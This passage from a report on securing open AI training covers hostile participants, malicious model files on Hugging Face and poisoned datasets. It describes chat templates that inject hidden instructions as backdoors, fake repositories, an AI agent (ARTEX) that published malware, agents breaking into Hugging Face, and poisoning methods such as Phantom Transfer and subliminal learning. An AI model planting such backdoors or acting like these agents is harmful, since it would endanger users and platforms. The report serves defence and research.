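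Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares whole updates. With n participants, of whom up to f may be hostile, it adds up the squared distances from each update to its n − f − 2 nearest neighbours and keeps the update with the smallest total. With four honest proposals and one hostile one, it keeps one of the proposals at 1.0.

All three methods assume a limit on the number of hostile participants. The median needs an honest majority. The trimmed mean must drop at least as many proposals from each end as there are hostile ones. Krum needs at least 2f + 3 participants to tolerate f attackers, so a group of twenty can tolerate eight. But these limits apply to identities, so one person with five accounts can defeat a median that would have withstood that person with one. Robust averaging therefore depends on some other mechanism to keep false identities scarce.

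A hostile minority can also do damage without standing out. Honest updates always differ somewhat because each computer sees different data. Baruch and colleagues showed in *A Little Is Enough* (2019) that harmful updates can hide within that variation. With 20% of participants hostile, they cut an image classifier's accuracy by half. They also planted backdoors in image classifiers without reducing accuracy. Fang and colleagues (2020) raised the error rates of models trained with Krum, the trimmed mean and the median. These experiments used models far smaller than today's language models, so 20% is not a threshold for a modern training run. They do show that keeping the share of hostile participants below a method's stated limit does not guarantee safety.

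Discarding unusual updates has a drawback even when everyone is honest. If only one volunteer has Portuguese tax documents, their updates will look unusual, and taking the median may remove what the model could have learned from those documents. Most large open runs avoid this by giving everyone random portions of the same dataset.

### Judging updates by their results

Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe a run by the company Templar that let anyone on Bittensor help train a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They decided against the more sophisticated averaging rules, many of which add a lot of computation or slow down learning. Their system, called Gauntlet, relies on validators, participants who stake money and score everyone else's work. A validator tries out an update and calculates

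score = L(θ) − L(θ − βΔ)

where L is the model's error on a random sample of training data, θ is the current weights, Δ is the update and β sets the size of the trial step. A positive score means that the update reduced the error.

Gauntlet also gives each identity its own portion of data. Honest training should improve the model more on that portion than on random data. If someone copies another participant's update, or submits one update under several names, this difference disappears over time and the score sinks towards zero. Each false identity then has to do its own training, which takes about as much computing as an honest participant uses.

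The payment rule also discourages splitting computing power across identities, because Gauntlet squares the scores before dividing up the money. If scores rose in proportion to computing power, ten processors behind one identity would earn 100 shares, while the same ten behind separate identities would earn ten in total. This should work on people who take part for the money, but a saboteur may not mind earning less.

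The run rescaled the updates from the fifteen highest-scoring identities before averaging them, so that nobody could dominate by submitting enormous numbers. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that a harmful update may still get in before its sender's score falls, and that the scoring may miss some malicious behaviour. Rescaling limits the damage from the first risk. The second is more serious for backdoors, because a random sample of ordinary text will almost never contain the trigger, so an update that improves the model in general can score well even if it also adds a backdoor.

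The same group then used Gauntlet for a model sixty times as large. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports training a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens. On average, 24.4 identities submitted updates in each round, and the run used updates from 16.9 of them, giving each about 6% of the weight. The run was open to anyone with the expected hardware, which was at least eight Nvidia B200 processors per participant. The price of that hardware excludes most volunteers, but it also makes extra identities costly.

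Lidin and colleagues counted at least 70 identities and call this a lower bound on the number of participants, because identities can change hands. But one operator could have held several identities at once, so there may have been fewer than 70 independent people. Without an identity authority, nobody can work out the true number from the blockchain's records.

Open registration did not remove central control either. Anyone could join the 2025 run, but the validator with the largest stake supplied the list of fifteen identities whose updates entered the model. Lidin and colleagues describe this as a simplification that later versions could decentralise.

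### Runs that exchange text

Other open training runs use reinforcement learning. Strangers' computers can generate the model's answers to the practice problems and send them in as text. They send no model updates, so the project can't protect itself by taking the median of updates instead of the average.

In *Hail to the Thief*, Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025) tested what a hostile participant could do in such a run. The researchers are from the University of Neuchâtel and Gensyn, a company that builds networks for shared training. Most of their experiments used four copies of a small model, one of them controlled by an attacker. On maths and coding tasks, that copy's poisoned answers gave the honest copies unwanted behaviour, with attack success rates of up to 100% in as few as 50 rounds. Success depended on the share of poisoned answers rather than the number of participants, so false identities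 would help an attacker here as well.

Blagoev and colleagues also tested two defences. One checks how likely the model would have been to write each answer, which works best when every computer runs the same model. The other uses a separate language model to judge the answers. The defences stopped every attack except one that made answers needlessly long but correct, since an honest answer can be long too.

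Gensyn's training method, described in *Sharing is Caring* (2025), leaves filtering to each participant. In the experiments, every computer discarded shared answers that carried no learning signal and chose at random from the rest. This doesn't check whether the remaining answers are trustworthy, and choosing at random gives more influence to whoever submits more answers.

The company Prime Intellect gave strangers much less freedom. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run for a 32-billion-parameter model in which strangers generated answers, while a trusted cluster did all the training. A formula assigned the questions, so nobody could pick easy ones. Each computer also had to send a compact fingerprint of the model's internal values, taken every 32 tokens. To confirm that the computer had used the right model, a validator could recompute these values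 up to 100 times faster than the computer had generated the answer. *TOPLOC* (2025), which introduced the fingerprint, reports that the method detected every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision in its tests, with no false alarms.

Further checks looked for answers that stopped too early or that a cheaper model had probably written. If a file failed, its sender lost money and their computer was expelled from the run. Together these checks make it hard for a stranger to pass off a hand-written answer as the model's, which was the threat in Blagoev and colleagues' experiments. They are stronger than Gauntlet's because the task is narrower. INTELLECT-2 prescribed the work and could check whether participants had done it, whereas Gauntlet lets participants improve on the prescribed training and so has to judge them by results.

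The system still required some trust. Volunteers' computers ran the tests on code that the model had written, and Jaghouar and colleagues describe checking only that the reported rewards fell within an allowed range. They also list as a limitation that the software that admitted computers and assigned tasks was centralised.

### Repeating the work, or guarding the door

A project can also check a computation by having several participants run it. Gensyn's *Introducing Judge* describes a system called Verde that does this. If two results differ, Verde finds the exact operation where they diverge, so that a referee with a modest computer can settle the dispute. Gensyn explains that honest participants with different hardware often get slightly different results, so it uses software that makes different devices produce identical ones.

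Nous Research, which runs the Psyche training network, accepts small differences between the updates that computers produce from the same data, and tries to decide how much difference is normal. Its *Democratizing AI* describes giving the same data to more than one computer and comparing the updates by three measures of similarity, since an attacker might fool any one of them. A strict threshold would punish honest participants, while a loose one would allow "subtle and consistent influence by attackers". The company calls a practical version of this check an open problem. *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana* says the company chose to screen participants centrally for its test network, with open entry to follow. *The Next Phase of Psyche* describes later runs as coordinated by blockchain programs "with no human intermediary", but automatic coordination does not solve the problem of verifying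 the work.

Repeating a task on several computers is also vulnerable to Sybil attacks, because it exposes cheating only if at least one of the computers is honest. An attacker who controls all of them can make their results agree, so no dispute arises.

The company Pluralis openly chose to have a central authority admit contributors. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which 330 contributed computers helped train an 8.6-billion-parameter model over 40 days. A central service, the Authorizer, tested each newcomer's hardware and connection and checked that it was running unmodified software. It then issued a short-lived signed credential. Other computers could verify the credential themselves, and the operator could expel a participant by refusing to renew it.

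Pluralis also kept the most sensitive jobs for itself. Contributors worked only on the middle layers of the model, and only the company's own computers did the averaging. This made the run less decentralised but gave strangers fewer ways to interfere. Once a computer had joined, the company could not directly confirm that it was doing the work, and had to rely on what the machine reported and what other participants could observe. Expelling someone has a lasting effect only if they cannot return under another name, so the credential's usefulness depends on the account check behind it.

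Even a perfect check on participants would not help if the dataset they train on were already poisoned.

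## Opening model and dataset files safely

No matter how a project chooses its contributors, someone has to open the files they send, and opening a file can be enough to run malicious code. In 2026, attackers repeatedly published fake models on Hugging Face to exploit this, some of which contained no weights.

### How loading a model can run code

The best-known danger comes from pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects to a file. According to Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page, it is the default format for weights in PyTorch, a widely used library for building models. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding an object, and a step can call a function on the computer that opens the file. Weights files normally use these calls to recreate arrays of numbers, but a malicious file can use them to run system commands as it loads. Since version 2.6, PyTorch has by default accepted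 only the kinds of steps that weights files normally need, but users can turn this restriction off.

Some repositories also include Python code. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, contains the code for most common designs, but a model with a new design may need extra code files, which its configuration file points to. Transformers is supposed to run these files only if the user turns on the trust_remote_code option. Turning it on is as risky as running any other program from a stranger.

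The chat template is a less obvious program. A chat model reads one continuous text, so before each answer the template joins the user's messages, the earlier replies and any standing instructions. GGUF, a popular format for running models on ordinary computers, keeps the template in the same file as the weights. Düzgün notes that models in other formats have one too, usually in a separate file. In those formats, it is often stored in the settings of the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Tokenizers can also come with custom Python code.

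If a server runs a template without restrictions, the template may be able to run commands on that server. Transformers and the main GGUF programs prevent this by running templates in a restricted environment. Even there, a template can add text to the conversation that the user doesn't see, because adding text is part of what templates normally do. Hodgkinson's *Trust at Inference Time* points out that the model can then behave unexpectedly even if its weights are clean. A template that adds its text only after a certain phrase gives the model a backdoor. Such a backdoor is much easier to find than one learned in training, because anyone can read the template.

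Most datasets are plain text, tables or images, which contain nothing to run, but the software that processes them can have flaws. The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 used a malicious dataset to attack its data-processing system, according to Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026).

### What safetensors removes and what it leaves

Hugging Face developed the safetensors format as a replacement for pickle. A safetensors file starts with a list of the name, size and position of each array of weights, and the rest of the file contains the numbers. Loading the file copies those numbers into memory, and the format has no way to call a function. The loader also rejects the file unless the listed arrays fill the rest of it exactly, so nobody can attach a program to the end.

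GGUF is less strict. Programs that run GGUF models read the parts listed at the start of the file and ignore anything after the last array. A program hidden there does nothing when the model loads, but other code can later extract and run it.

The "safe" in safetensors applies only to loading the weights file. The same repository may still contain custom code, a harmful template or a malicious configuration file. Converting a model from pickle to safetensors removes any code in the weights file but preserves everything the model has learned, including any backdoor.

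A flaw in the Transformers library meant that one malicious entry in a model's configuration file could make the library download and run an attacker's code, even when the user had turned trust_remote_code off. SiliconANGLE's *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model* (2026) reported that the security company Pluto Security disclosed the flaw on 4 June 2026. *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code* (Tarre, 2026) lists versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x as vulnerable. *Malicious Hugging Face Models Could Trigger Remote Code Execution* (Underhill, 2026) reports that the attack also needed an optional package that is common on machines with graphics processors.

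People and automated systems had downloaded the vulnerable versions about 232 million times before a fix came out. The number of exposed machines must have been far smaller, since many downloads are repeat installations and not every machine had the extra package. Even users who had followed Hugging Face's security advice were exposed.

### How hub scanners work and what they miss

Hugging Face's *2024 Security Feature Highlights* describes two file scanners. ClamAV, an antivirus program, compares files with known malware, and Picklescan looks for dangerous code in pickle files. The hub has since added scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog, and Cisco supplies an updated version of ClamAV.

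Picklescan uses a list of dangerous functions, so it can miss harmful ones that are not listed. ReversingLabs, another security company, found two malicious models that the scanner had not flagged, probably because their creators had packaged them in an unusual way. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* quotes ReversingLabs researcher Zanki as saying that such lists are "not scalable or adaptable" as threats change. PyTorch's restricted loading instead lists what is allowed and refuses the rest. This blocks many new attacks, but it also blocks some harmless files.

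Adding functions to a scanner's banned list can increase false alarms, because harmless models sometimes use the same functions. JFrog, which sells a scanner, says its scanner reduced false positives by 96%. If earlier tools wrongly flagged 1,000 clean models, that would leave 40. The figure does not measure how many malicious models the scanner misses.

Large files are another gap in scanning. Hugging Face has described its virus scan as covering every file, but Cornelißen (2026), in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face*, reports that the hub's documentation limits the scan to files under 2 GB. Many weights files are larger than that. Even a 7-billion-parameter model quantized to four bits per parameter takes up about 3.5 GB.

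### Fake models in 2026

In May 2026, a fake copy of OpenAI's Privacy Filter became the top trending repository on Hugging Face. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) reports that it received about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours, and calls these numbers "almost certainly artificially inflated". The names of 657 accounts that liked it followed two patterns that looked automatically generated.

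The attackers had copied OpenAI's model card almost word for word and added an instruction to run a script from the repository. On Windows, the script fetched and ran software that stole passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets. Users ran the script themselves, so the attack did not depend on a flaw in any file format. HiddenLayer also found nearly identical scripts in six repositories that another account had uploaded two weeks earlier.

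In October, Pluto Security found fake versions of Qwen2, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. The fakes were aimed at servers with graphics processors. *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* (Antipov, 2026) summarises the findings. Pluto traced 31 malicious repositories, with more than 32,000 downloads in total, to seven accounts. The most popular repository had 28,412 downloads but contained no model, only a script that used the victim's machine to mine cryptocurrency. Some versions also gave the attacker remote access.

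The script ran if the user had turned on trust_remote_code. The hub's Protect AI and JFrog scanners missed it because they checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, and the script was harmful but written in ordinary Python. Hugging Face deleted the accounts behind the first wave, and the attacker uploaded 19 more repositories within days. Pluto estimated that the main wallet had received about $5,000. The number of victims is unknown, but the researchers saw nine machines, apparently from one cluster, start mining at the same time and stop about six minutes later.

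In November JFrog caught an AI agent publishing malicious models and described the incident in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that on 24 November a new account published what looked like a version of Meta's Llama model. The repository contained code for stealing passwords and access keys. That code could run through custom model code, pickle files or, on a server that did not restrict templates, the chat template.

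Fourteen seconds after the upload, the code ran on the machine that had created it and sent that machine's secrets to Hugging Face. The secrets included an API key and a database password, and showed that the uploader was ARTEX, an AI agent for attacking computer systems, running on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. JFrog has not identified the person directing it.

The account also published nine malformed repositories to test how software loads tokenizers. Five hours after the first fake, it published another with no weights, and the hub's scanners did not flag it. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign of a real victim. The agent was careless, but the case shows how quickly an attacker can try a new version after a scanner catches the old one.

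### Malspark's scan of the whole hub

Two days later Malspark, Düzgün's security project, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face. Faisal (2026) reports in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* that 226,310 of them held GGUF files, with 2.56 petabytes of weights in total. Malspark read 572,184 chat templates without running any of them, according to ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026). It found five malicious repositories, all GGUF models from two accounts. Together they had been downloaded 2,428 times by 27 November.

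Two of the models came from an account called Mir2k and accounted for 1,946 of the downloads. Each had a Windows trojan, a program that gives an attacker control of the computer, hidden after the weights. The account uploaded them on 22 and 24 November with harmless templates, then replaced both templates on 26 November. The new templates made the models begin every answer with a command that would extract and start the trojan. Loading a model did not infect the computer, because the user had to copy and run the command. People who had downloaded the models before the change had the trojan but not the templates that produced the command.

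The other account, timdedid, published three identical models aimed at agents that can run commands. When a user's message contained "What is", the template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script. Düzgün could not recover the script, so its purpose is unknown.

Antivirus programs and pickle scanners did not flag the five repositories. Hugging Face disabled all of them after Düzgün's report, but by then they had been downloaded 2,807 times. On 29 November, a copy of one timdedid model was still available on Ollama, another model-sharing site. Cornelißen confirmed from its checksum that it was the same file.

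Five repositories out of 3.27 million is about one in 655,000. This is reassuring for the attacks Düzgün looked for, which were harmful templates and programs hidden in GGUF files. The scan did not look for backdoors learned in the weights, which take a different kind of test to find, so we can't use it to estimate how many models have them.

### Opening a stranger's model, step by step

The safest starting point is a data-only format, usually safetensors rather than pickle, because such a format stops code hidden in the weights file from running. Hugging Face advises against using pickle files in production. When a model exists only as a pickle file, keeping PyTorch's restricted loading on gives much of the same protection.

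The next step is to refuse custom code by leaving trust_remote_code off and not running any scripts from the repository. That would have stopped the fake Qwen2 models and the fake OpenAI repository. It only works with an up-to-date copy of Transformers, as the June flaw showed. It also rules out some legitimate models with new designs, unless somebody on the project can read their code. Chat templates need the same caution, and ThreatRoundup recommends loading a GGUF model with a reviewed template instead of the one inside the file. For a fine-tune, the original developer's template is often good enough.

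Then the user should pin an exact revision. Every saved change to a repository has its own identifier, and a program can request that version instead of the latest one. This stops an uploader from replacing a file after the user has checked it. Someone who had pinned a Mir2k model on 25 November would have kept the harmless template but also the inactive trojan. Cornelißen recommends recording the file's checksum too, but a matching checksum shows only that the file is unchanged. Pinning also doesn't control what a script downloads from elsewhere. The fake OpenAI repository fetched its commands from another website, so the attacker could change them without changing the repository.

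Scanning comes after pinning so that the user scans the same files the program will load. It catches known malware, suspicious pickle files and, with a suitable tool, hidden data and harmful templates. Düzgün's free tool, gguf-radar, checks GGUF files without running anything in them and can rebuild a clean file with the same weights. Cornelißen had not tested the tool and, because it was only two days old, suggests reading its code and running it in isolation. The last step is still needed after a clean scan.

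Finally, the user should load the model in isolation, on a virtual machine or a spare computer that holds no passwords or private files and has little or no internet access. This limits the damage if the earlier steps miss something. Underhill recommends keeping long-lived passwords and keys off any system that loads models and restricting its outgoing connections. The malicious code that ARTEX published would have had little to steal on such a machine and no way to send it out.

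Isolation can fail too. A later version of the fake Qwen2 malware could break out of a container, a common and fairly light form of isolation, and take over the server running it. Isolation also can't protect a user who copies a command from the model's answer and runs it on their everyday computer, as Mir2k's victims had to do. Its protection ends once a project puts the model to real use.

### Why file checks can cover a whole hub

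Malspark's scan is good evidence that one small group can check every public model for certain kinds of tampering. This is possible mainly because a file format's rules are the same for every model. A checker can detect extra data after the weights without knowing what the model is for.

Such checks also require little data, because the start of a GGUF file contains the template and shows where the weights should end. A scanner can compare that point with the file's total size without downloading the weights. By comparison, downloading 2.56 petabytes over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about eight months. An open-source project listed by Ecosyste.ms checks GGUF templates by fetching only the beginning of each file. The hub already scans files whenever someone changes them, so it could run checks like these on every new version. Repeated scans matter because a one-off scan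 on 25 November would have found Mir2k's hidden trojans but not the templates that activated them.

Reviewers can handle the false alarms from a template check. A check that wrongly flagged 0.01% of all repositories would raise about 327 false alarms across the hub. Reviewing them might take a few days, since a person can read a template in minutes and many models share the same one. Rebuilding files reduces the work further. A GGUF file doesn't need any data after the weights, so a hub could rebuild the file without that data and not have to decide whether it was malicious.

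Custom Python code is harder to check on this scale because a program can do harm in more ways than a scanner can predict. This is why the fake Qwen2 models got through. A hub can still find every repository that requires custom code, and could hold back those from new accounts until a person has read the code. That would slow down some honest developers, but most users load models that don't need custom code and would notice no difference.

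## Screening a contributed dataset for poison

A model can still learn something harmful from a dataset that passes every file check. Screening examines the records themselves, and it starts with making sure that users will train on the same records the maintainers examined.

### Datasets that change after review

The maintainers of many large image datasets publish only web links and captions, often because they lack the storage or the legal right to share the pictures. Users download the pictures from the original websites, so a website's owner can swap a picture after the maintainers have reviewed it. If the website's domain name expires, anyone can buy it and do the same.

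Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied ten datasets whose images are downloaded from listed web addresses. For $60 a year, an attacker could have bought enough expired addresses to control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. The researchers bought some expired addresses, served no images from them, and counted more than 800 downloads in six months that an attacker could have poisoned. In a private test, they replaced 1,000 images in LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and a model trained on the result misidentified a chosen image 60% of the time. They also looked for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none.

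The researchers' defence was a checksum for every picture. The maintainers publish the checksums with the links, and the download program discards any picture that doesn't match. Six of the ten datasets adopted this defence, but three similar datasets released later did not. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, the program behind about three-quarters of the requests they received. PyPI's *img2dataset* page shows that this option is off by default, so published checksums protect only the users who turn checking on.

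A strict checksum can reject harmless pictures, because websites often resize or recompress them. Carlini and colleagues had an original copy of Conceptual Captions 3M, a dataset of 3.3 million pictures. Five years later, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched the original exactly. A strict check would have thrown away 62% of the surviving pictures, most of them probably harmless. A looser checksum that accepts similar-looking pictures would keep more of them, but an attacker could design a poisoned picture to pass it.

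Storing the pictures avoids this trade-off. *Public Domain 12M* (2024) keeps its own copies, which it can do because the pictures are in the public domain. *ScatSpotter* (2024) recommends identifying each dataset version by a checksum of its contents instead of a web address, so that any change produces a new identifier. This is easy for the Portuguese tax dataset, which is all text and fits in one repository. But link lists remain in use. *Theia* (2026) describes rebuilding an image dataset from its links with a program that rejects broken files and replaces dead links with others from the list. Those checks would not catch an intact picture substituted for the original.

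Text datasets have a related problem with Wikipedia, which publishes copies of all its articles on a predictable schedule. If someone vandalises an article just before the copy is made, the bad text stays in the copy even after an editor corrects the live page. The estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of the text is based on this weakness. Carlini and colleagues found that most of the smaller language editions they examined were more exposed than the English one.

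Carlini and colleagues proposed two changes to how Wikipedia is copied. Copying the articles in random order over 24 hours would protect 89.5% of them from a malicious edit timed to land just before the copy, assuming editors take 2.5 hours to notice it. Holding the copy for a day and applying trusted moderators' corrections before release would raise the share of bad edits caught from 50% to 90%. Wikimedia researchers acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues do not report that Wikipedia made either change. An open project can likewise delay releasing new contributions, provided somebody reviews them in the meantime.

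### Duplicates and odd words

Fixing a dataset's contents with a checksum does not help if the dataset was already poisoned when the maintainers computed the checksum. The simplest first step in screening is to remove duplicates, so that if a contributor submits the same poisoned record hundreds of times, the model will train on only one copy.

Exact matching misses copied records that have been even slightly edited. In *Measuring Duplication, Leakage, and Rendering Dependence in Malware-as-Image Benchmarks* (2026), exact matching removed 26.0% of one collection of 10,281 images, while near-duplicate matching removed 34.4%. Neither method stops a contributor who writes every record from scratch, which language models have made easy.

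A word-frequency check looks for words that are much more common in the new dataset than in a trusted one. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, calculated a ratio for each word w:

ratio(w) = f(w, new) / (f(w, trusted) + 1/N)

Here f is the word's share of all the words in a dataset, and N is the size of the trusted dataset. The 1/N prevents division by zero when the trusted dataset lacks the word. The check removes every record containing a word whose ratio is above a threshold. The researchers set this threshold so that the check would flag at most 5% of a clean dataset.

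This works well against triggers made of rare or invented words. In one test it caught every record with such a trigger and flagged no clean ones. But it caught nothing in a dataset that used answers about Israeli dishes to change a model's behaviour, presumably because the individual words were ordinary.

A perplexity check flags records that a language model finds hard to predict. If the model gave every token in a record a one-in-20 chance, the record's perplexity would be 20. Random characters score far higher, so this check should catch gibberish like that in the 72-model experiment. It won't catch false statements written in fluent prose, because they can be as predictable as true ones.

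Both checks penalise honest but unusual records, so a project needs a trusted dataset from its own field, which it may not have. Detectors that learn for themselves what normal text looks like have not solved the problem either. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of three such detectors and a language-model reviewer on poisoned contributions to a fine-tuning dataset. Most set-ups found none of the poisoned records, which read like ordinary questions and answers on the subject.

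### Looking at records from inside a model

Poison that looks normal to a reader may still stand out inside a model. The spectral signatures method, from *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Madry, 2018), starts by training a model on the suspect dataset. For each record, the maintainers save the model's representation, a list of numbers from one of its inner layers. They then take all the records with the same label, such as all the pictures labelled "dog", and give each one an outlier score:

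score(x) = |(R(x) − R̄) · v|

R(x) is the representation of record x, R̄ is the average representation for x's label, and v is the direction in which the representations vary most. The score measures how far a record lies from the average in that direction. The maintainers remove the records with the highest scores and retrain the model.

The method works because a trigger gives all the poisoned records something in common, as *SCRUB-FL* (2026) explains. Suppose 98 clean records lie at 0 along v and two poisoned ones lie at 10. The average is 0.2, so each clean record scores 0.2 and each poisoned one 9.8.

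*Backdoors in Neural Models of Source Code* (2020) found that one direction was not always enough to identify poisoned records in program code, so the researchers combined the scores from ten. They removed 1.5 times as many records as they expected to be poisoned. A project that did the same and expected 100 poisoned records would remove 150, losing at least 50 good records if its estimate was right and 150 if the dataset was clean.

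Tran, Li and Madry also state when the method is reliable. If ε is the poisoned share of the data, there must be a threshold along the main direction of variation that fewer than ε of the clean records exceed and fewer than ε of the poisoned ones fall below. This is unlikely to hold for a few hundred poisoned documents in a pretraining dataset, where that direction would almost certainly reflect something ordinary such as language or topic. The method also requires training on the suspect data first, which is practical for a fine-tune but not for pretraining.

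Activation clustering, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2018, uses similar internal numbers but splits the records with each label into two groups. A small, distinct group may contain records that the model recognises by their trigger, or honest records on a rare subject, such as the only questions in the tax dataset about fishing boats. A person therefore has to check the group before deleting anything.

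### Reviewing and rewriting the text

A language model can also read the records and judge what they mean. This can catch openly harmful answers, records that don't belong and, if the model knows the subject, false statements. In Draganov and colleagues' tests, the main reviewer, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-mini, caught every record with the invented trigger word. After the researchers told it what to look for, it also caught every record in the Israeli-dishes dataset, which the word-frequency check had missed.

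In another test, the wording of harmless-looking answers followed a secret code. A GPT-5 reviewer given the code flagged all 1,035 records with such answers and none of the 1,035 ordinary records.

Real maintainers rarely get such hints. Without them, the GPT-5.1-mini reviewer flagged 7.8% of a clean dataset, a rate that would produce about 4,000 false alarms in 52,000 records. A reviewer model can also miss many poisoned records, as the screening models did with the agent recordings.

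Instead of detecting poisoned records, a project can have another model paraphrase every record in the hope of destroying the exact wording that carries the poison. This should break a trigger that depends on a rare phrase, if the model rewrites the questions as well as the answers. It doesn't remove false facts, because a good paraphrase keeps the meaning, and it can introduce new errors, such as a wrong tax rate or deadline.

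### Traits hidden in unrelated text

All these methods look for a sign of the poison in the wording, meaning or pattern of the records. In 2025 Cloud and colleagues found that a model can pass a trait to another model through data that seems unrelated to the trait, which they called subliminal learning. They told a teacher model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student, another copy of the same model, on those numbers, and it came to prefer owls too.

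*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia et al., 2026) traces most of the effect to a single direction in the model's internal numbers. Telling the teacher to love an animal shifts these numbers in one direction, which slightly changes the digits it writes. As the student learns to imitate the digits, its own internal numbers shift the same way, and if the student is a copy of the same model, that shift also makes it fond of the animal. Reversing the shift in a trained student removed more than half of the trait. Different models represent ideas along different directions, which would explain why the effect does not normally pass from one kind of model to another.

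The effect is also fragile. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found it only when they trained an adapter, not when they trained all the weights. It mostly vanished when the standing instructions in the test differed from those in training. One student model mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with matching instructions but only 12.9% without any instructions, slightly above the 8.9% before training. The limit to adapters does little to protect volunteers, who often train adapters because they take less computing power.

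Finding the trait in the data is difficult even for researchers who know it is there. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) reports that the original model's internal activity showed no sign of the trait when the model was run over such datasets. For some datasets, the changes that training would make to the model gave a partial clue, but the researchers would probably have missed it if they had not already known the trait. In *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026), Weckbecker, Jena and colleagues tried to trace the behaviour to the records responsible and succeeded only in some settings. A project would also have to notice the behaviour before it could trace it.

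The finished model may be easier to check than the dataset. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities*, Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues (2026) identified the hidden trait of nearly every student model from its weights.

If hidden traits passed only between copies of the same model, a project could guard against them simply by finding out which model wrote a contributed dataset and training a different one.

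### Phantom Transfer

Draganov and colleagues found that this precaution isn't enough. Their poison is innocuous text that carries a faint bias in favour of a person, country or religion. The dataset held 52,000 instruction examples, mostly everyday requests with short, sensible answers. Their four main student models were OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 Mini, Google's Gemma 3 and the open model OLMo 2. They tested biases towards Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin and the United Kingdom.

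They then asked each student 50 versions of a question such as "Name your favourite country". Over 32 training runs, the students named the favoured target 51% of the time on average, compared with 0.25% after training on clean data. The bias passed between unrelated models, including from Gemma 3 to GPT-4.1.

The researchers tested eleven data-level defences, including a baseline that deleted records at random. The table gives the results for the main ones, averaged over the four students and four targets.

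| Treatment of the poisoned dataset | Answers naming the target |
|---|---|
| Delete 10% of records at random | 56% |
| Word-frequency check against an ordinary dataset | 52% |
| Word-frequency check against a clean version of the same dataset | 53% |
| Reviewer that did not know about the attack | 53% |
| Reviewer told the target and how the attack worked | 48% |
| Paraphrase every answer | 36% |

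Random deletion is unlikely to have strengthened the bias, so differences of a few points are probably noise. Only paraphrasing clearly reduced the bias, and it still left it far above the clean level. No word-frequency check or reviewer flagged more than 6% of the poisoned records, roughly the rate at which they flagged clean ones. The same kinds of filter had caught every record containing the invented trigger word.

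The other five defences, tested on GPT-4.1 Mini, did little better. The target still appeared in 36% to 78% of answers after filtering with spectral signatures, depending on the target, and in 30% to 64% after activation clustering. The test most favourable to the defender used a classifier trained on real samples of the poison, which no ordinary project would have. This classifier removed the bias towards Stalin entirely, but the other three targets still appeared in 34% to 56% of answers.

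Nobody has fully explained how the bias spreads between models. Draganov and colleagues suggest that models learn similar associations from pretraining, so slight habits of wording and framing lead different models to the same target. This would fit with the bias surviving a paraphrase. They could not reproduce the bias at full strength by shifting the teacher's internal numbers in one direction, so Blank and colleagues' account of subliminal learning may not explain it.

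Unless the researchers stated otherwise, every record in the experiment's dataset was poisoned, so even a perfect filter would have had to delete all of it. The results are strong evidence that the filters couldn't recognise this poison, but they don't show that a small amount of it would affect a large, mostly clean dataset.

Further tests suggest that the effect depends on the share of records that are poisoned, not the number. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean records had about as much effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, which is also 40% poisoned. Clean data can therefore dilute this kind of bias, whereas Souly and colleagues found that triggers need a near-constant number of poisoned records. Records with only a few reasonable answers also carried less of the bias than open-ended requests did, so a dataset about tax rates may be at somewhat lower risk.

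A version of the attack with a trigger worked even when half the dataset was clean. The trained models favoured Catholicism more when a question mentioned Reagan, and this bias persisted both after screening by the fully informed reviewer and after paraphrasing.

Screening might work better than these results suggest. The reviewer, GPT-5.1-mini, was a small model, and a stronger one might notice more. Draganov and colleagues saw nothing odd in the samples they read, but they did not formally test human reviewers. They also tested only short answers, so the results could differ for a dataset of long explanations.

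### Questioning the trained model

A project that can't find poison in the data can still examine the model it trains. Draganov and colleagues tried this on models with the bias towards Reagan, using three kinds of audit. In the first, called Petri, one language model questioned the trained model at length and another judged the conversation. Petri's scores were about the same for poisoned and clean models.

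Asking direct questions worked better. The researchers asked things like "What's your favorite thing?" and had GPT-5 judge whether something was wrong. GPT-5 flagged every poisoned model in every trial, but it also flagged a clean model in 30% of trials. It often could not identify the problem, and it mentioned Reagan in at most 40% of trials on any model.

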